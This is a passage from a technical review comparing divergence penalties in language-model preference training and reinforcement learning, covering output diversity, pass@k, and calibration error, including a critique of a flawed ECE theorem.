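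Any lasting gain in pass@k on such problems must have another source. One possibility is that the penalties spread the same average reward differently across easy and hard prompts. Another is that they differ in how well they help the policy recover correct answers it loses during training. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own samples, so once a correct answer stops appearing in them, the penalty gives almost no signal to bring it back. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, which can still include that answer.

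*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected other f-divergences as a way to stop models from getting worse on repeated attempts. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the narrowing of outputs to reverse KL, and replaces it with an approximation to forward KL. However, it uses forward KL to fit the policy to a target distribution, so its results can't show what happens when forward KL is the penalty.

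*SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, acknowledges that forward KL and other f-divergences can widen the range of answers and improve pass@k. But it groups them with methods that loosen the constraint keeping the model close to the reference model, and notes that loosening it often makes training unstable, leading to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single try.

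## Does the choice of divergence change calibration error?

The choice of divergence may affect calibration error, but nobody has shown that another penalty does better than reverse KL with a larger β. The evidence is one experiment and a theorem whose proof contains an error, both from Wang and colleagues. In the experiment, expected calibration error (ECE) rose during training, apparently least under the penalties that require the smallest changes to the model. No other published study appears to compare ECE across divergence penalties.

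### The theorem

OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-4 less well calibrated. Wang and colleagues found that f-DPO kept a model closer to the original than reinforcement learning did for comparable performance, so they asked whether this also preserves the original model's calibration.

Their theorem limits how far the ECE of one policy, π₁, can exceed the ECE of another, π₂. For KL and Jensen–Shannon the limits are:

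ECE(π₁) − ECE(π₂) ≤ average over prompts of 2√(2 KL(π₁, π₂))

ECE(π₁) − ECE(π₂) ≤ average over prompts of 4√(2 JS(π₁, π₂))

If π₂ is a well-calibrated reference model and π₁ stays very close to it, π₁ should be well calibrated too.

Even if the theorem were correct, it would rarely be useful. ECE can't exceed 1, so a limit of 1 or more rules nothing out. If the divergence is the same for every prompt, the first limit reaches 1 when KL is 0.125, and the second when Jensen–Shannon is 1/32, or about 0.031. (This is the textbook Jensen–Shannon divergence, half the version in the f-DPO loss.)

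Those distances are small. In a two-way choice, moving the probability of one option from 50% to 75% gives a KL of 0.13. In a written response, KL adds up across tokens, so a policy that drifts by 0.01 per token exceeds 0.125 after 13 tokens.

### Where the proof fails

ECE compares confidence with accuracy across predictions that share a confidence level. In their proof, Wang and colleagues treat ECE as equal to a per-input error, which is the gap between the model's probability and the true probability on each input, averaged over inputs. They justify this step with the tower rule, which lets them calculate an average by first averaging within groups.

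The tower rule doesn't apply here because both formulas take an absolute value. ECE averages within a group first and then takes the absolute value, while the per-input error does the reverse. If a model's probability is too high on one input and too low on another, the two errors can cancel in ECE but not in the per-input error.

Suppose half of all inputs have the true label 1 and half have the true label 0. Model A gives both labels 50% on every input. Each label is right half the time, so the model's ECE is 0. Model B always gives the true label 51% and the other label 49%. The labels it gives 51% are always right and the labels it gives 49% are always wrong. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.49 in both groups, so its ECE is 0.49.

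| | Model A | Model B | Change | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true label | 0.50 | 0.51 | +0.01 | – |
| ECE | 0 | 0.49 | +0.49 | 0.04 |
| Per-input error | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The KL between the two models is only 0.0002, but the ECE rises by about 12 times the theorem's limit. The violation gets worse as the models get closer. If model B gave the true label a probability of 50.1%, its ECE would be 0.499 and the limit would be 0.004.

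This weakness of ECE was known before f-DPO. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives the same kind of example and cites papers from 2008 and 2018 for the observation that tiny changes in predictions can change ECE a lot. Gopalan and Hu (2025) repeat the point in their survey of calibration measures, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proves that, for a finite set of possible inputs, the jump can happen only where several inputs share one prediction. This may make the jump less of a concern for real language models, which almost never give thousands of inputs exactly the same probability. But researchers usually sort similar predictions into bins before they calculate ECE, which brings the cancellation back. With ten equal bins, model B's predictions of 49% and 51% fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and its ECE is 0.49.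 With eleven bins, they share the middle bin, the errors cancel, and its ECE is 0. Gopalan and Hu point out this dependence on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

Wang and colleagues keep the claim in later versions. They still write in the abstract of their conference paper that divergence constraints "directly influence" ECE, and Wang's 2025 dissertation repeats the proof with the same faulty step.

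### What remains of the theorem

The rest of the proof is sound and establishes the limit for per-input error. Averaging can cancel errors but can't create them, so ECE is never larger than the per-input error. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar inequality for multiple-choice questions.

So if the reference model's probabilities are nearly right on each individual input, a policy close enough to it must have a low ECE. A low ECE for the reference model doesn't guarantee this. Whether the probabilities are nearly right on each input is hard to check, because a dataset usually has only one label per input, which isn't enough to determine the true probability.

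We could also keep the idea by changing how we measure calibration error. ECE equals the best average score of an auditor who bets, separately at each predicted probability, on whether the model is too high or too low. Against model B, the auditor bets one way at 49% and the other way at 51%. Smooth calibration error allows only bets that change gradually with the prediction, so these two bets must be almost the same. Model B's smooth calibration error is only about 0.005.

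Gopalan and Hu prove that smooth calibration error changes by at most twice the average change in the predicted probability. For binary predictions, combining this result with the inequality between KL and total variation that Wang and colleagues use gives an upper bound of √(2 KL), half the original bound. A theorem of the kind Wang and colleagues wanted therefore holds, but for a different measure of calibration.

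That theorem does not directly apply to preference training, because the penalty covers the policy's distribution over every possible response, while a test on preference labels compares only two. Both responses may be so improbable that the policy could reverse which one it favours with almost no effect on the overall KL. A small divergence in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy's pairwise predictions stay close to the reference model's.

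### What perfect training would give

In theory, whether the penalties differ in calibration depends on how researchers compute predictions from the model. The f-DPO loss contains a predicted probability that people prefer one response to another, σ(β f′(u₊) − β f′(u₋)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average loss is lowest when this prediction matches the share of people who prefer each response. This is true for every f in f-DPO, so with a flexible enough model and perfect training, all of the penalties would give perfectly calibrated predictions of preferences.

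The result changes if confidence means how often the policy would write one response rather than the other. Take the earlier example in which 80% of people prefer response A to response B and the reference model finds them equally likely:

| Penalty | β | Policy's probability of A | Excess over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 20.0 points |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 96.5% | 16.5 points |
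| Reverse KL | 0.42 | 96.4% | 16.4 points |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 80% | 0 |

Forward KL is slightly better calibrated than reverse KL at the same β. Reverse KL matches this calibration when its β is raised to 0.42, and raising β further removes the calibration error. This last result depends on the reference model assigning equal probability to A and B.

### The experiment on preference labels

Wang and colleagues tested calibration on preference labels with the same model (Pythia 2.8B), dataset and six penalties as in their diversity experiment. They trained with each penalty at β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and measured ECE throughout training.

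They report that ECE rose during training and that a larger β limited the rise. They don't rank the penalties or give a table of values. They show the results only as smoothed curves, with a separate graph and scale for each penalty.

The axis scales give a rough idea of the ranking, because plotting software normally fits them to the data. The middle column below gives the lowest and highest labels on each ECE axis in Wang's dissertation, which are not the exact ends of the curves. The last column repeats how much rarer a rejected response has to become for the reward margin to reach 1 at β = 0.1, if the preferred response's probability doesn't change.

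| Penalty | Labels on the ECE axis | Rejected response becomes rarer by |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.34 to 0.38 | 44,000 times |
| Reverse KL | 0.34 to 0.38 | 22,000 times |
| α = 0.3 | 0.335 to 0.350 | 102 times |
| α = 0.5 | 0.335 to 0.345 | 36 times |
| α = 0.7 | 0.336 to 0.342 | 20 times |
| Forward KL | 0.334 to 0.338 | 11 times |

The labelled axis range for reverse KL is ten times as wide as for forward KL. If the axis ranges reflect the curves, ECE rose most under reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, and hardly at all under forward KL. The penalties fall into the same two groups as they did for diversity and accuracy.

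This ranking could easily arise because the penalties restrain the model to different degrees. The less a penalty requires the model to change, the narrower its range of ECE. The forward KL model in the diversity experiment also did little better than guessing on preference pairs, so it had learned too little to have much chance of becoming overconfident.

Someone with the original values from the models that Wang and colleagues trained could test this explanation without training anything new. To reach the same margin, the rejected response needs to become only three times rarer under reverse KL with β = 0.9, but eleven times rarer under forward KL with β = 0.1. If restraint is all that matters, ECE should rise no more in the reverse KL model than in the forward KL model.

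### Why the error starts so high

All six scales start near 0.34, so the models were badly calibrated on this task even when training had changed them very little. That undermines the practical argument for the theorem. Staying close to a well-calibrated model is useful, but here it would mainly preserve a large existing error.

Wang and colleagues probably didn't calculate confidence from the implied rewards, given the high starting ECE. Before preference training, every probability ratio is 1, so the implied rewards are equal and f-DPO predicts 50% for each pair. With the two responses in random order, the starting ECE would be zero.

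They describe the predicted probabilities as "the exponentials of normalized scores", which is ambiguous. They may have rescaled the probabilities of the two responses to add up to one, or they may have divided each response's log-probability by its length, in which case the exponential would be a typical probability per token.

The second reading would fit the numbers if this typical probability were about 0.165 for both responses. The labeller always chooses one of the two, so half of the responses count as correct, and the gap is 0.5 − 0.165 = 0.335. ECE would then rise whenever training made both responses less likely, as DPO can, even if the model's prediction of which one people prefer didn't change. The second reading is only a guess, but until someone confirms it or rules it out, even the rise in ECE is hard to interpret.

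### The claim of lower calibration error

The abstract of Wang's dissertation claims more than the calibration experiment tested. It credits f-DPO with "lower expected calibration error (ECE)" straight after a comparison with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the experiment includes no PPO models. The comparison with PPO rests on f-DPO's smaller divergence and on the theorem meant to connect divergence to ECE.

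If "lower" instead means lower than DPO with reverse KL, the graphs give the claim some support at equal β, but they don't show that the advantage remains when the models have learned equally well. ECE reportedly still tended to increase during training in every version of f-DPO.

### Calibration on factual questions

Slocum and colleagues provide better evidence that the training objective can affect calibration, though they didn't compare divergences on this task. They trained Mistral-7B with Soft Preference Learning (SPL), as they did for their mathematics experiment, then measured ECE, Brier score and accuracy on the TruthfulQA and MMLU questions.

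The DPO model was noticeably less well calibrated than the SFT model on both datasets. Raising SPL's global temperature (the entropy weight divided by β) above 1 lowered its calibration error, which soon fell below the SFT model's. Accuracy stayed similar, and was slightly higher than DPO's at global temperatures just above 1. Slocum and colleagues report these results only in graphs.

SPL's advantage may not require a new training method. At the optimum, the global temperature acts on the DPO policy's probabilities for whole responses. If the response is one letter, ordinary temperature scaling does the same thing. For example, if a DPO model gives A 97% and the other three options 1% each, a temperature of 2 reduces A to about 77% under both methods and leaves the other three tied.

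The equivalence may not be exact, because the test prompt asked models to start with a letter and they could continue writing afterwards. The small gain in accuracy also suggests that training did more than rescaling, because temperature can't change which letter is most likely. Still, the calibration experiment compares SPL only with the SFT model and plain DPO, not with a DPO model at a fitted temperature.

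The result suggests that much of the overconfidence after DPO comes from a lack of entropy. An alternative divergence that raised entropy might help in the same way, but Slocum and colleagues included f-DPO only in their diversity experiment. Kim and colleagues repeated f-DPO but also concentrated on win rates and diversity.

### Why preference training causes overconfidence

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on the same data, using the small model Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. For classification questions, each DPO pair contained the correct label and a randomly chosen wrong one. Because the methods used the same data, the difference in calibration is more likely due to the training objective than to the data.

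The paper attributes the problem to "reward exploitation", but the formula for the optimal policy gives a simpler explanation for DPO. The experiment used β = 0.05. Suppose the evidence on a yes-or-no question justifies 60% confidence in "yes", or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the reference model is undecided. The optimal DPO policy raises the odds to the power 1/β, here the 20th, and becomes 99.97% confident. Under a forward KL penalty with the same β, the policy would be about 94% confident, which is closer to 60% but still far too high.

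In a related explanation, Xiao and colleagues argue that preference training makes a model favour one response more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

### Temperature scaling and other repairs

Developers can correct much of this overconfidence after training. The method that needs the fewest resources is temperature scaling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a small set of labelled questions to find the temperature that gives the lowest calibration error.

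Xiao and colleagues compared several ways to repair calibration on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three had been trained with DPO, and the fourth, Vicuna, with reinforcement learning. They adjusted each model using 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), then tested it on 2,000 other questions from those datasets and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a different science dataset. Each cell below shows the ECE on the first three datasets, followed by the ECE on ARC-Challenge.

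| Model | No repair | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.190 / 0.101 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.122 / 0.082 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.101 / 0.050 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.187 / 0.112 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

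Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct answer a probability slightly below 100%. Calibration-aware fine-tuning, which Xiao and colleagues propose, trains the model further on the correct answers to the 3,000 questions.

On the familiar datasets, temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. It transferred less reliably to the new dataset, where it removed 74% of the error for Vicuna but only 12% for Olmo2. Calibration-aware fine-tuning had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in six of the eight comparisons and slightly raised accuracy on the familiar datasets, but requires retraining.

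The advantage of fine-tuning also depends on the measure. The table's ECE uses only the probability of the most likely option. Xiao and colleagues also report a classwise version, which uses the probabilities of all four options. On that measure, temperature scaling beat calibration-aware fine-tuning for all four models on the familiar datasets.

They also tried to raise accuracy by training on the question text as well as the answers, with an added penalty for calibration error. Mistral's accuracy on the familiar datasets rose from 63% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.098, worse than with temperature scaling. When they trained a model on the calibration penalty alone, its ECE fell almost to zero, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing.

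*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) instead adjusts the model and its calibration together. One objective discourages overconfidence by acting on entropy, while another preserves the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper describes temperature scaling as often more effective than label smoothing, which matches seven of the eight comparisons above.

### Would a different divergence still help after temperature scaling?

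In the simplest case, miscalibration is easier to correct after training with reverse KL than with forward KL. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and β is 0.1. The optimal reverse KL policy multiplies every correct log-odds by 10, so a temperature of 10 restores all of them exactly. Under forward KL, an answer that should get 80% confidence needs a temperature of about 2.4, while one that should get 60% needs about 5.2, so no single temperature can correct both. Real models won't follow these formulas exactly, but a lower ECE straight after training doesn't guarantee a lower one after temperature scaling.

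Temperature scaling also can't change the order of items by confidence, which a better training method might. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found every general-purpose model substantially overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. In a two-way decision, a temperature of 9 reduces 99.99% confidence to about 74%. But because the order stays the same, the adjustment can't help a moderation service choose which cases to send to a human reviewer.

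A divergence that improved this ordering would have an advantage over temperature scaling, which can't improve it. The only calibration measure Wang and colleagues report is ECE, and such an improvement can't be detected from ECE alone.

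## What happens in reinforcement learning with these divergences?

In reinforcement learning, models trained with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence often solve more problems than models trained with reverse KL when given many attempts at each problem. But in the most complete comparison, only the forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and alpha-divergence runs also trained on stored correct answers from the reference model, and this extra training may explain much of the gain. The evidence on ordinary text is older and mixed.

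### Penalties inside the PPO reward

Wang and colleagues compared f-DPO with PPO on the film review task. In PPO, the policy writes responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes a response more likely if it scored higher than a second model, the value function, predicted. Developers usually apply the reverse KL penalty by subtracting β log u from each response's reward.

Training became unstable when Wang and colleagues added forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence to the reward in the same way. Forward KL is an average over the reference model's responses, but PPO samples only from the policy, so the formula must weight each response by 1/u. That weight is huge for a response that has become rare. The middle columns below, calculated from the formulas in their appendix, show how much reward such a response loses in units of β, with negative numbers indicating a bonus.

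| Penalty | Charge when ten times rarer | Charge when a hundred times rarer | Charge that would reduce the divergence, ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −2.3 | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon | +4.3 | +64.4 | −1.7 |
| Forward KL | +23.0 | +460.5 | −9.0 |

Wang and colleagues blame the size of these penalties, because the value function can't learn to predict rewards that vary so widely. That is plausible, but their signs suggest a second problem. PPO treats each reward as a fixed score, even though the penalty changes with the policy. This makes no difference on average for reverse KL, but it does for the other two divergences.

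The last column uses a general gradient formula from *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. All three entries are bonuses because a response that has become too rare needs to become more likely again. With forward KL in the reward, PPO instead penalises the rare response, which makes it even rarer and increases the next penalty. If Wang and colleagues ran the formulas as printed, this feedback loop could destabilise training even with a perfect value function.

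They then removed the penalty from the reward and reduced it directly by gradient descent alongside PPO, which avoids both problems. This gave better results than the first version for Jensen–Shannon, forward KL and the alpha-divergences, the penalties whose values were erratic.

f-DPO reached a given reward with less divergence from the reference model than either version of PPO. PPO was tried with four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 0.3, while f-DPO used a single β of 0.1. PPO also trained on the same classifier score that later measured its success. Both differences should have helped PPO, which makes f-DPO's result more impressive. But PPO has many other settings, and Wang and colleagues describe a search over only one of them.

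These runs provide little evidence about variety, because Wang and colleagues report entropy, self-BLEU and distinct-n for f-DPO but not for PPO. A model that stays close to its reference model isn't necessarily more varied than one that moves further away.

### Diversity scores from GPT-2

The earlier *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* does include diversity scores. Its method fits a policy to a fixed target, so any difference in results between divergences comes from imperfect training. Most of the experiments used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and texts of up to 40 tokens.

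The target favoured text with positive sentiment in one task and text containing a particular word, such as "amazing" or "Wikileaks", in another. Perplexity, in the fourth column, measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Divergence used for fitting | Sentiment: self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Sentiment: entropy | Sentiment: perplexity | Word task: share of texts with the word | Word task: self-BLEU |
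|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.62 | 159.1 | 58.9 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.64 | 158.0 | 59.7 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Total variation | 0.65 | 157.6 | 59.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Reverse KL | 0.70 | 151.0 | 53.2 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

On the sentiment task, reverse KL produced the least varied and most fluent text and scored highest for sentiment. The self-BLEU gap is large compared with the reported spread of 0.01, but the entropy gap is no bigger than its spread of 8 to 10. On the word task, the paper found no significant difference in diversity, but forward KL was worse at producing the word. Even when distance was measured by forward KL, it ended further from the target than the others, probably because its training signal was so noisy.

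No divergence was best for every target. Reverse KL was best at balancing the genders of people in generated biographies, though apparently with some loss of entropy. Jensen–Shannon beat forward KL at producing factual summaries and code that compiles. The researchers tuned the training settings only once, on forward KL, so a lack of tuning can't explain its weak results. They recommend Jensen–Shannon as a default because it offered a good trade-off between alignment and diversity in every comparison they plotted.

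That recommendation doesn't apply to f-DPO, where Jensen–Shannon's diversity on the sentiment task is close to forward KL's. When used as a penalty in the dialogue experiments, however, it behaved almost exactly like reverse KL.

Another test helps explain why reverse KL narrows a model's output. The researchers took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2, a target it could certainly represent. Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply, then recovered as the model covered the rest of the target. The early drop therefore came from how training proceeded, and it became permanent only in tasks where the model might not have been able to match the target. On the sentiment task, the divergences ranked in the same order for models up to 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests that moderately larger models still have this problem.

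### Training on checkable answers

Much recent reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standard algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average, so it needs no value function. After this training, a model usually does better than the original model on a single try, but it may do worse when both get many tries.

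*The Choice of Divergence* attributes part of this loss to reverse KL and the rest to training with no divergence penalty. It proposes having the reference model attempt every question eight times before training. Questions the model nearly always gets right go into one set, each with a stored correct answer, and the rest go into another. The policy then trains on the harder set for reward without any penalty, and on the easier set using only a divergence loss that keeps the stored answers likely.

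The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using the BIRD dataset. The researchers tested the model on BIRD, on a second SQL dataset called Spider, and on six sets of math problems not used in training. Neither GRPO nor its variant DAPO, one of the baselines, had a divergence penalty in this experiment.

| Training | BIRD, one answer (%) | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer (%) | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
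|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
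| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Reverse KL did about as well as forward KL on BIRD itself, but it trailed by 5 points on Spider's pass@16 and by more than 12 on mathematics, where it did worse than no penalty. On OmniSQL-32B, a larger model, forward KL raised BIRD's pass@16 from 79.8 to 80.8 and Jensen–Shannon raised it to 81.9, while GRPO and DAPO lowered it slightly. That experiment did not include reverse KL.

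The researchers also trained models on mathematics. No method improved Llama's single-try accuracy much. Its average pass@k fell from 55.1 to 49.6 under reverse KL, but only to 54.4 under forward KL and 54.2 under Jensen–Shannon. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved a great deal, and its average pass@k was 68.0 under reverse KL, 70.4 under forward KL and 70.7 under Jensen–Shannon.

The Qwen result depends on very few problems. Forward KL's 2.4-point lead comes entirely from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, which have 30 problems each. The forward KL model solved five more of those 60 problems than the reverse KL model, and the small differences on the other five test sets cancel out.

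### Stored answers or a different divergence?

The reverse KL model used no stored answers. It trained for reward on all the questions, easy and hard, and its penalty used only answers from the current policy. The forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and alpha models all trained on stored answers. Comparing the two groups therefore tests the effects of the divergence and the stored answers together.

Forward KL can't really be separated from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, because its loss on a stored answer is −log π(y) plus a constant. An appendix to *The Choice of Divergence* acknowledges this and describes the method as a form of experience replay, an older technique in which a model keeps training on saved examples so that it doesn't forget them.

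The run with α = 0.2 is the closest to a control, because it uses stored answers but its divergence is fairly close to reverse KL. On mathematics it scores 57.9, against 48.5 for reverse KL and 61.0 for forward KL, so it closes about three-quarters of the gap with a divergence still far from forward KL. On Spider's pass@16, however, α = 0.2 does no better than reverse KL, and scores rise only as α moves towards 1.

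Even that rise may have more to do with strength than with shape. Suppose a stored answer has become half as likely as it was under the reference model. The loss pulls its log-probability back up with a force of η × u × |f′(u)|, where η is the coefficient on the divergence. The researchers tried Jensen–Shannon at three values of η, so there are seven runs to compare:

| Divergence | η | Pull on the stored answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
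|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 68.1 | 80.8 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0037 | 69.1 | 80.1 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0041 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.0046 | 70.4 | 83.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.05 | 0.0051 | 70.9 | 83.8 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.2 | 0.0203 | 72.4 | 84.1 |

BIRD's pass@16 rises with the pull in every row, whichever divergence supplies it, and Spider's nearly does. Jensen–Shannon comes first or last on BIRD depending only on its coefficient, and the version in the main comparison had a coefficient 20 times larger than the others. The same calculation for an answer that has become ten times rarer gives almost the same order, with Jensen–Shannon at 0.05 two places lower. (The scores differ by only a few points, and each comes from the best of three training runs, selected by pass@16 on BIRD itself, so the perfect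 order is partly luck.)

Changing the stored data while keeping Jensen–Shannon also had a large effect. In the main experiment, the easier set contained the 2,248 questions that the reference model answered correctly at least six times out of eight. When the researchers put every question into both sets, BIRD's pass@16 rose from 72.4 to 76.6, above the reference model's 75.0, and Spider's rose from 84.1 to 90.3. But accuracy with one answer fell from 62.8% to 57.4%, below GRPO's. By comparison, the choice between forward KL and Jensen–Shannon changed BIRD's pass@16 by 0.8 points.

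They also tried a stricter rule, storing all eight answers to the 692 questions that the model never got wrong. This gave 61.4% with one answer and a pass@16 of 73.5 on BIRD and 87.2 on Spider. They recommend this version, and its results suggest that storing several answers per question may help more than storing one answer each for a larger number of questions.

It would help to settle the question to train a model with the reverse KL loss, u log u, on stored answers, but this experiment is missing. The loss can be calculated on them just as the others can. If that model, with η adjusted to give a similar pull, kept as much of its pass@16 as the forward KL model, the benefit would come from the stored answers.

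A smaller test in the same paper measures variety more directly. The researchers built a model that wrote SQL solutions in five recognisable styles, trained it further, and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with a reverse KL penalty, most answers were in a single style. Forward KL preserved considerably more variety. If the styles were equally accurate, the optimal policy under either penalty would have kept their original proportions, so the collapse must have happened because training didn't reach that optimum. Stored answers could prevent this by exposing the model to the neglected styles again.

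### Precision and coverage in Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues avoided part of this confusion by training every model on its own current answers. They used DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters, and Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They trained on about 10,000 solvable problems and held back 200 for testing.

Their target distribution is the reference model's distribution with incorrect proofs removed and the correct ones left in their original proportions. The optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty also approaches this target as β shrinks to zero. They fitted policies to the target with a range of alpha-divergences, then measured precision (pass@1) and coverage (pass@256). The values of α below follow this report's scale, which is the reverse of theirs.

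The results, presented mainly as graphs, form a fairly smooth curve. With α at 0.005 or below, close to reverse KL, the models were about as precise as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and usually had better coverage. At α = 0.75, the model had the best coverage of any method tested and was still considerably more precise than the reference model. When given many attempts, models with α at 0.25 or less only matched the reference model or fell behind it. GRPO without a penalty was far ahead of the reference model with one attempt but behind it with 16.

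The team also counted which proof steps and earlier theorems each model used. Models that drew on a wider range tended to have better coverage and worse precision. For one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. The Lean study is unusual among studies with checkable answers because it links pass@k to a separate measure of variety.

With a strong reverse KL penalty (β = 0.1), GRPO also became more precise while keeping most of its coverage. This model and the α = 0.75 model each lost the ability to solve only three problems within the sampling budget, while plain GRPO and the model closest to reverse KL lost many more. The α = 0.75 model still had better coverage than the β = 0.1 model, but Kruszewski and colleagues tried at least eleven values of α and only one large value of β. A full sweep of β might have produced a reverse KL model nearer the curve.

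The SQL experiments show the limit of that approach. The researchers tried several strengths of reverse KL and kept η = 0.01 because above 0.02 the model no longer learned better than DAPO. They chose the value for accuracy, so it may not be best for preserving variety. But the results suggest that a penalty strong enough to protect variety can stop a model from learning, at least when it applies equally to questions the model has mastered and those it hasn't.

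Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity, but they leave open how. A limited model might have a different best fit under each divergence, or each divergence might lead training along a different path towards the same fit. They suggest starting near forward KL and moving gradually towards reverse KL. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained near reverse KL throughout, the path would matter. The GPT-2 model that recovered its entropy under reverse KL is some evidence for the first explanation, but it was far smaller and had a target it could represent.

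Other papers disagree about how much the direction of KL explains mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes it to reverse KL, while *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* and GX-Chen and colleagues show that policies can collapse under forward KL too. These positions are easier to reconcile if the divergence matters mainly when training stops before the optimum, because the amount of collapse would then also depend on the model, the data and the length of training.

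Training in the Lean study was also unstable near forward KL, when α was about 0.5 or higher, until the team capped the largest training signals. Forward KL had been similarly noisy with GPT-2 and in PPO. The Lean study's results cover one base model and one kind of problem.

### From pass@k to dialogue

Pass@k on mathematics depends on skill as well as variety. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from zero to 2% per attempt, its pass@64 on that problem rises from 0% to 73%, even if every correct answer it writes is identical. The forward KL model in the SQL experiment also beat the reverse KL model by more than 6 points on Spider with a single answer, so part of its advantage there came from forgetting less.

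Much of what these experiments measure is forgetting. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that models trained with reverse KL or no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems that the reference model had solved. Preventing this forgetting helps a model answer a wider range of questions, but it doesn't necessarily make the answers to a single question more varied. A model could still solve every SQL problem it solved before training, yet write the same message ten times when a user asks for ten birthday messages.

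Correct answers to a checkable problem all earn the same reward, but in dialogue a reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score. Preserving diversity in dialogue therefore means keeping responses with slightly lower scores.

Stored answers would also be harder to choose for a chatbot, because no program can identify correct condolence messages the way one can select SQL queries for the easier set. Developers could store the responses with the highest rewards, but they would risk rehearsing the narrow range of responses they were trying to avoid. They could instead store a random sample from the reference model, but that would include responses with the model's flaws.

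## Which models and datasets do the claims rest on?

The evidence on f-DPO comes mostly from GPT-2-large, Pythia 2.8B and one dialogue dataset, Anthropic HH. The largest model in the f-DPO experiments below is Mistral-7B. A study of image generation recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the margins are small. More recent work suggests that a model can lose much of its output diversity before preference training starts, when no divergence penalty can prevent this.

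### The studies

The first row covers a method that fits a policy to a fixed target, the next five cover f-DPO, and the last covers reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

| Study | Base model | Data | Divergences | Penalty strengths | Repeated training runs | Judge of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* | GPT-2, up to 1.5B | Thirteen tasks | Both KLs, Jensen–Shannon, total variation | Fixed targets | Spread reported | Automatic scores |
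| Wang and colleagues, film reviews | GPT-2-large (774M) | IMDB | Both KLs, Jensen–Shannon, three alphas | One | None reported | Sentiment classifier |
| Wang and colleagues, dialogue | Pythia 2.8B | Anthropic HH | Same six | Three, for calibration only | None reported | Preference labels; GPT-4 |
| Kim and colleagues, dialogue | Pythia 2.8B | Anthropic HH | Both KLs, Jensen–Shannon, four alphas, chi-squared | One | Unclear | GPT-4 |
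| Kim and colleagues, summaries | GPT-J (6B) | TL;DR | Reverse KL, chi-squared | One | Unclear | GPT-4 |
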